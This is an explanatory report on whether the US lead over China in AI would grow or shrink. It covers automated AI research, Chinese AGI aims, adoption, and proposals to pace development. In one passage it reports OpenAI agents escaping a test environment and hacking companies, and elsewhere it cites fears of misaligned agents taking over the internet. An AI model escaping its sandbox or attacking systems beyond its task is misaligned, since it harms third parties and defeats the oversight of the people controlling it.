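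If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient allows the same chips to run twice as many researchers. L is then the amount of compute, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Efficiency gains speed up if λ is larger than β and slow down if it is smaller. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 13% less time than the one before, and if the first takes three months, an infinite number of doublings would take less than two years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. A modest change in these values, which are hard to measure, can therefore turn explosive growth into a slowdown.

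Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, since a physical or practical limit would stop it first. His objections concern growth before that limit. The equation models an increase in the number of AI workers but not in their ability, so it may understate what a laboratory could achieve by improving both. However, the prediction of infinite growth depends partly on the choice of formula. Ord gives examples of growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

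Ord also argues that economists' models neglect the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Infinite growth would require this time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new system always took at least a few weeks, growth could still be very fast, but he expects the most explosive period to end once laboratories can't shorten the cycle any further. The generation time also determines how many generations a lag amounts to. A rival six months behind would trail by two generations if each took three months, and by 13 if each took two weeks.

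Forethought has also studied progress beyond software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them. This would take longer than improving software because it requires new factories, and the delay would give China more time to build up its own chip industry.

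AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) were divided on the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. Across three related questions, however, the median respondent did not expect such an acceleration overall. The researchers answered in 2023, before AI agents did much of the programming in leading laboratories, so their answers are less informative than measurements from 2026.

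### How much AI speeds up research today

In one of the earliest careful measurements, in early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later models, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up could be much larger, because the experiment had lost some of the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI.

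AI companies reported much larger effects on their own work. Anthropic calculated in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic published these figures days after it filed to go public.

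More code does not necessarily mean more research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered the case where a laboratory's work other than programming is a strict bottleneck. A commenter on Kwa's analysis worked out that if this other work took half of the staff's time, even infinitely fast programming could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the new code is worth little.

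The strongest evidence of a real acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's summary, more training compute did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Other causes, such as hiring or a research breakthrough, might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted.

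Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The public evidence also supports a smaller speed-up. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR thought Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The share sale may have given Anthropic a reason to exaggerate its progress, but the company had also promised extra security and monitoring once AI doubled its pace of progress, which gave it a reason to be slow to announce a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR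 considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves about tenfold. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. AI has mainly sped up work on methods, so these must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding new methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the estimate to about ten.

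Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, compares this to a researcher who gets ten days of work done each day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up factor of about 12. Her estimate is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's. If labour and experiments matter equally, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 32 times as fast, while the project's figure is 25.

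OpenAI's staff seem to value AI much less. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best programming agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and the two companies may use AI differently, but the answer is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic suggested in April that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold speed-up across all activities very unlikely.

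AI's contribution also varies between tasks. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required code for running finished models. AI does worst where judgment matters and no program can check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). As long as people have to choose which ideas to pursue, their number and skill will limit the speed of research, and China's large supply of researchers will remain useful.

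METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Whether China would fall behind

If only American laboratories had sped up, the lag should already have grown. Chinese models trailed by about seven months in late 2025. If American companies had then doubled their pace while Chinese companies did not speed up, a year later the Americans would have made 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the Chinese 12. The gap would have grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to 19, which takes nine and a half months to cover at the doubled pace. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, the lag would have been about eight and a half months.

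The actual lag in late 2026 was perhaps six to eight months, so Chinese companies have probably sped up too, unless most of the American acceleration is in unreleased models. That is possible, since METR's evidence included three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen.

Chinese companies have several ways to keep up, including using American methods, which still leak. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But leaks would help less during an intelligence explosion. If the leader were advancing at ten times the old pace and a method took three months to reach China, the leader would by then have made the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary progress.

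Chinese companies can also automate their own research, either with American tools, as MiniMax did with Claude Code, or with their own models, such as Kimi K3. If Chinese laboratories get each generation of research tools about six months after American laboratories do, they advance equally fast and their lag does not grow. They would fall further behind if American companies kept their best models for internal use, or if Chinese companies lacked the chips to run their own models on the same scale.

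China's shortage of chips is probably the greater obstacle, because automated research uses a lot of compute. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median comes to more than half a million dollars over a working year, several times what a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the work still occupies chips, and Chinese laboratories have far fewer to spare.

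## Whether China is pursuing the same goal

Forecasts of the lag often assume that both countries are trying to build the same thing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing puts most of China's chips into one national effort to keep up with American AI. If the Chinese government has no such ambition, that effort may never begin. But Chinese companies have their own aims, and several of their founders want to build AGI.

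### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In his view, they want a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices more productive. Their main programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and the United States has nothing like it. China could in principle meet that goal with models no better than today's, because it concerns only how widely people use AI.

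Problems at home explain some of these priorities. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots could do some of the work that a shrinking labour force leaves undone.

There is also no public sign of a national AGI project. In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. The Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is meant to make the country self-sufficient in chips. A secret AGI project is possible, but it would need a great many chips, and Chinese companies say they can't get enough.

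Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a 2025 event why American claims about AI had not destabilised relations more. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard those claims, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, answered that Chinese policymakers care far more about putting AI to use in the near term. Chan attributes these priorities partly to shortages of chips and capital, so Beijing might take more interest in AGI if it had more of both.

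### Signs of growing interest in Beijing

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and analysts could safely read it that way in 2017. But Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. The term therefore now seems to mean AGI.

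China's five-year plan promises only to "explore" ways of developing AGI. The promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* lists quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion among the plan's other priorities. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

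Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees and describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. One of his examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with money from the city government and the science ministry. Supporting one institute is much less than a national effort. But Qian notes that state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of AI Plus, so money meant for adoption may also fund that research.

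Xi has spoken about AI more often and more strongly in 2026. In January he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). The comparison is close to the usual definition of transformative AI, so Xi may expect AI to transform the economy without caring whether any system counts as AGI. He also asked for a "whole-of-nation" approach to developing Chinese technology, but warned provincial governments against reckless spending.

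In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at a conference in Shanghai that July, Xi (2026) praised open source and AI Plus and said that AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, but she was not sure he meant by it what Western safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks that Beijing considered the dangers of the models themselves remote while Chinese models lagged, and has given them more attention as Chinese models have approached the frontier.

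In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos system, which finds security flaws in software, had alarmed Beijing, and officials had pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai announced in August that it had done so. The episode suggests that the government will press for a frontier capability once an American company has demonstrated it, at least if the capability threatens China's security.

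Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is not evidence that Beijing wants to build superintelligence. Trump had adopted the term as a new name for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, according to *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026).

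### What Chinese laboratories want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that AGI came before profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he compared reaching AGI to climbing stairs. DeepSeek worked on step-by-step reasoning in 2025 and on agents in 2026, and its next step is continual learning, which would let a model accumulate experience as people do. He expects such models to take over more human work and help develop better AI. American companies describe a similar path to AGI.

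Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, also aims to build AGI. In an internal letter of 11 July, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), he called AGI the destination and short-term profits scenery along the way. Mint adds that Z.ai plans to spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling such systems a critical path to AGI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is pursuing AGI too. He gave one of the main speeches at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

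These founders have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Liang was addressing investors, and Z.ai's market value had risen about tenfold in the six months since it listed its shares. But DeepSeek has made choices that fit its stated aim. For example, it does not plan to put much effort into generating video, because Liang doesn't consider it central to intelligence.

Many Chinese scientists have a different idea of AGI from the one common in American laboratories. Qian found that they often think human-level intelligence requires a body. In their version of self-improvement, a robot acts in the physical world, observes the results and uses them to update its model. This would be much slower than software improving software. If they are right about what AGI requires, China's factories and robots would be an advantage, but if they are wrong, laboratories that take this approach could fall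 further behind.

Leading Chinese companies are pursuing programming agents as well as robots, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in such agents. In February 2026, MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement, the term American companies use, so an analyst who searched only for "AGI" and "self-improvement" would miss both reports. Qian thinks most technical readers would call the work recursive self-improvement.

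### Whether there is a race to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which justify it by citing the prospect of Chinese AGI. In a later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race with China "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if the American story becomes widely accepted.

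This argument was stronger in 2025 than in late 2026. Chinese officials now speak openly of a contest with the United States over AI, and Z.ai has reorganised its research around AGI. But there is still no good evidence that Beijing's goal in that contest is AGI.

Beijing's aims may have little effect on when a Chinese laboratory builds transformative AI. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier, according to a 2026 essay in The Wire China. Those people had wrongly inferred this from the government's interest in practical uses. Both models came within months of the best American ones without a national AGI project.

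Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at AGI-Next that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out for themselves, perhaps within a few months. If the same is true of transformative AI, a Chinese laboratory could have it soon after an American one, even if Beijing never planned for it. The Chinese laboratory would probably be second because, Yao said, researchers in China prefer safe problems to ones that may have no solution, such as continual learning.

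The government could change the length of the lag. Liang told investors that China's main disadvantage is in resources rather than technical knowledge, and the state could shorten the lag by pooling companies' chips. Stricter regulation would lengthen it. After Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish. Beijing might also respond to an American breakthrough by starting a national project, as it responded to Mythos with a smaller push, but a project that began only then would have to start with the chips China already had.

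### What the investment figures leave out

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures cited in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). At first sight, this suggests that only the United States is seriously trying to build AGI.

The figures exclude state money, which matters more in China. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates that Chinese guidance funds, which combine public and private capital, invest about $16 billion a year in companies likely to be working on AI. Adding all of it to Stanford's figure for China would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 10. This may count some of the money twice, and the estimate uses a broad definition of AI. Public money would barely change the American total, since the federal budget for research on AI and information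 technology was $11.2 billion in 2025.

State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, which summarises a New York Times report. American private investors spent one and a half times that amount in 2025 alone. China's government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, but that money has not necessarily been spent, and much of it may go to robots or chips. Chan mentions, for example, a new $138 billion state venture fund that has robotics as a key target.

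Stanford's figures also seem to exclude what large companies spend on their own data centres. Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is more than Stanford counts for the whole of China. Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025, only four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly average. But several American companies are spending on that scale, and four of them planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026.

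A tally of investments in 2025 would also have omitted DeepSeek, one of China's most important laboratories, because it refused outside capital for years and completed its first fundraising round only in 2026.

The American advantage in computing power, about 7 to 1, is a better guide to what each country can do, because it measures what the money has bought. Neither ratio is strong evidence of intentions, since a country that wanted AGI but had little capital and few chips would also have low figures.

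### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

Transformative AI also arrives, in an economic sense, when it changes how a country works. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known argument that this change matters more than who invents the technology. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which keep improving and have uses in most industries.

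Ding argues that a country gains more from a new technology when businesses throughout the economy use it to become more productive. This takes decades, and it depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry. A common theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating the new industry and taking most of the profits, but Ding argues that those gains are smaller and come earlier.

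In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mass-production methods through American industry, helped by the broad training of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan took the lead in important parts of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because computing spread more widely through the American economy.

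On this view, AI Plus could bring China more power than a few months' lead in AI models would. But Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so his theory doesn't necessarily favour China.

His historical cases may also be a poor guide to transformative AI. Unlike the steam engine, AI that matched human engineers could do much of the work of adapting itself to each business, which would make a large supply of trained engineers less valuable. His theory also matters less if a country can gain a decisive military advantage before most of its economy has changed.

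### Which country is adopting AI faster

A report released before the Shanghai conference put AI adoption in major Chinese industries above 80%, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). This figure means little without a definition of adoption, since a factory that uses one chatbot and one run largely by AI might both count.

Other evidence is mixed. Recorded Future judged that the spread of AI will very likely decide who benefits most from it, but found it unclear which country was ahead in spreading it. China had more patents for AI applications in many industries, though a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. Yao said many AI products for businesses still come from the United States, where companies are more willing to pay for them. Recorded Future also judged that Chinese regulation delays products meant for the public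 but probably not frontier research, which is the opposite of what a country focused on adoption would want.

VandeHei notes that Chinese companies make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. This doesn't show how much AI Chinese businesses use, because American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer service, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Cheap Chinese models can also speed up adoption in America.

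China has a clearer lead in industrial robots. By Stanford's count, it installed more than 295,000 in a year, compared with 34,200 in the United States. China has about four times as many people, so it installed roughly twice as many per person. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, but the figures show that Chinese manufacturers have more practice at automating their work.

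Robots that need more AI are still at an early stage. Unitree, a Chinese company, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on assembly lines. Chan considers American companies among the best at making the AI models that control robots, but thinks they may struggle to manufacture robots in such numbers. VandeHei puts China far ahead in self-driving cars, while Chan writes that Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the world leaders.

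### Whether China could build it second and be transformed first

China would be transformed first if its businesses more than made up for the laboratories' lag by adopting the technology faster. The table shows how much faster they would have to adopt it if a Chinese laboratory finished seven months after an American one.

| Time American businesses need to adopt transformative AI | Time in which Chinese businesses would have to do it | Minimum reduction in time |
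|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Less than 9 years 5 months | 6% |
| 5 years | Less than 4 years 5 months | 12% |
| 1 year | Less than 5 months | 58% |

If adoption takes decades, as in Ding's examples, a seven-month lag hardly matters, and the country that is better at adoption will be transformed first. If AI speeds up its own adoption so much that it takes the United States only a year, China would have to adopt it more than twice as fast to catch up.

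The result may also differ between industries. Automating office work requires little new equipment apart from chips, and the United States has far more of those than China. Automating factory work also requires robots, parts and electricity. China makes more robots than the United States, and VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity over the next five years. Transformative AI could therefore plausibly change offices first in the United States and factories first in China.

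Even in factories, China would need enough chips to run the models. The chips also have to be where businesses can use them, because provincial governments earlier rushed to build data centres and left some of the computing power idle. VandeHei expects China to introduce advanced AI across society faster than the United States only if it first catches up in both models and chip production.

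## What a deliberate slowdown would do to the lead

The estimates so far have mostly assumed that American companies develop AI as fast as they can. In 2026 several of their leaders proposed slowing down so that safety research could catch up. A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still arrive first. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

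### How often the leader can afford to wait

Amodei's most specific proposal would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Suppose each wait delays the company's next model by its full length, China starts seven months behind, and Chinese companies keep their pace. One wait would reduce the American lead to four to five months, and a second would reduce it to one to three. After a third, American companies would be somewhere between one month ahead and two months behind.

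But Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too. If they suffer a share s of every American delay, the lead in months after n waits of w months each is:

remaining lead = 7 − n × w × (1 − s)

| Number of waits | 60 days, China keeps its pace | 90 days, China keeps its pace | 60 days, China suffers half the delay | 90 days, China suffers half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
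| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | 3 | 1 |

Nobody has measured s, and one half is only an illustration. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow American ones, so Chinese progress probably depends heavily on American progress. That dependence would weaken as the lead shrank, because a follower close behind has less to copy. Stopping distillation would also weaken it. American companies would then have a longer lead, but each month of waiting would shorten it by closer to a full month.

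The table is also too pessimistic because a company can keep working with its older models and human researchers during a wait, so it loses less than the full 60 or 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for a waiting period that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If the lead would otherwise have been seven months and China kept its pace, the United States would still be about five months ahead at the first milestone and two to three and a half months ahead at the second. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

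Other kinds of slowdown would shorten the lead by different amounts. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the lead might hardly change. Limits on research inputs such as compute would shorten the lead, though perhaps by less than expected. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and halving American compute would eventually shorten the lead by about that much.

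A waiting period may also have a loophole, because it restricts a company from using its new model for research but not from selling it. If the company released the model during the wait, a Chinese laboratory could use it to speed up research before the company itself was allowed to.

### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence letter. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became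 necessary, and were not yet asking anyone to do so. An international effort implies a role for other countries, but the letter left open what would happen if China refused to take part.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do.

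In September, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In the meantime, Amodei wanted to maximize the American lead through chip controls, protection against theft and measures against distillation.

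He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but in November he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Democracies could therefore gain that time by slowing down only if the lead grew first or Chinese companies slowed down too.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), added the waiting period to a list of principles for American legislation. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also backed three bills that would tighten export controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

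### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he thinks American companies have over China.

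The effect is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Both men may be right, since a large model can be weeks late without much effect on the date when AI becomes dangerous.

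Anthropic is also trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. If it kept to this throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects that AI research would be automated about two weeks later and office work about four weeks later. The 14-day rule has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again with every new model.

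Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new training dates, and that it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. Its shares began trading 11 days before the essay appeared. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

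One company's delay reduces the United States' lead only a little, because the lead depends on whichever American company is in front, and Anthropic's rivals have not stopped. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Whether regulation would hand the lead to China

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, thinks the United States has no time to spare because it is "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he warned that bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race". He suspects that some companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. He also argues that American rules bind only American companies, and that while those companies wait for permission,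 a Chinese laboratory can publish its weights for the whole world to use, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. President Trump opposed a slowdown in September for a similar reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

The table above supports Sacks insofar as a rule that delays every model could use up the whole lead after three or four models if China kept its pace, even if a single delay looks harmless. Bans on data centres would also reduce the American advantage in compute. But his argument is weaker against requiring approval before release, which he singled out. A company can keep improving its models while it waits for approval, and Chinese companies have to wait longer for something to copy. The waiting company could lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese laboratories.

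Many safety rules would hardly slow AI developers down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical demands: that companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. These cost little compared with training a frontier model. This answers a blanket objection to regulation, but it doesn't show that waiting 60 to 90 days would have little effect on the lead.

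### Whether the lead has to grow first

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants regulation but thinks the United States should widen its lead first. In his interview with Froman, he said that as long as China is close behind, it will be extremely difficult politically, and perhaps unwise, to pass rules that would let it come closer. A president might have to choose between stopping AI systems from hacking companies and keeping American technological supremacy. McGuire also expects China to cut corners on safety if it thinks it can catch up. He proposes making Chinese companies rely entirely on Chinese technology, to gain "time and space" for good regulation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also recommend extending the lead to gain time, and add that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

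Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their compute abroad and get a further fifth from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Without these two sources, they would have about 55% of their compute left. If each doubling of compute equals a little over three months of progress, then by a rough estimate they would fall almost three months further behind, enough for one 90-day wait. If American companies also ended all copying, the lag would be about 16 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to secure. Neither policy is likely to succeed completely, and the smuggled chips already in China will stay there. The effect would also take time to appear, whereas Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

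Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to accept a slowdown. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead had to be, and none had a clear answer. Benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to worry, such as China's electricity supply or its number of engineers. In Qian's view, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. McGuire could answer this objection by saying how many months ahead the United States must be for him to support a slowdown, but he did not give a number in the interview.

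Widening the lead may also make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper argues that Amodei expects this outcome and wants to prevent it with chip controls, whereas in the model the sprint ends when the follower grows more afraid of catastrophe. That is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. But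 the model describes a follower's incentives, and a follower short of chips might sprint and still not catch up.

### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is too short to solve the alignment problem, however carefully the United States uses it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. No plausible American lead would last that long, so China would probably have to slow down too. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

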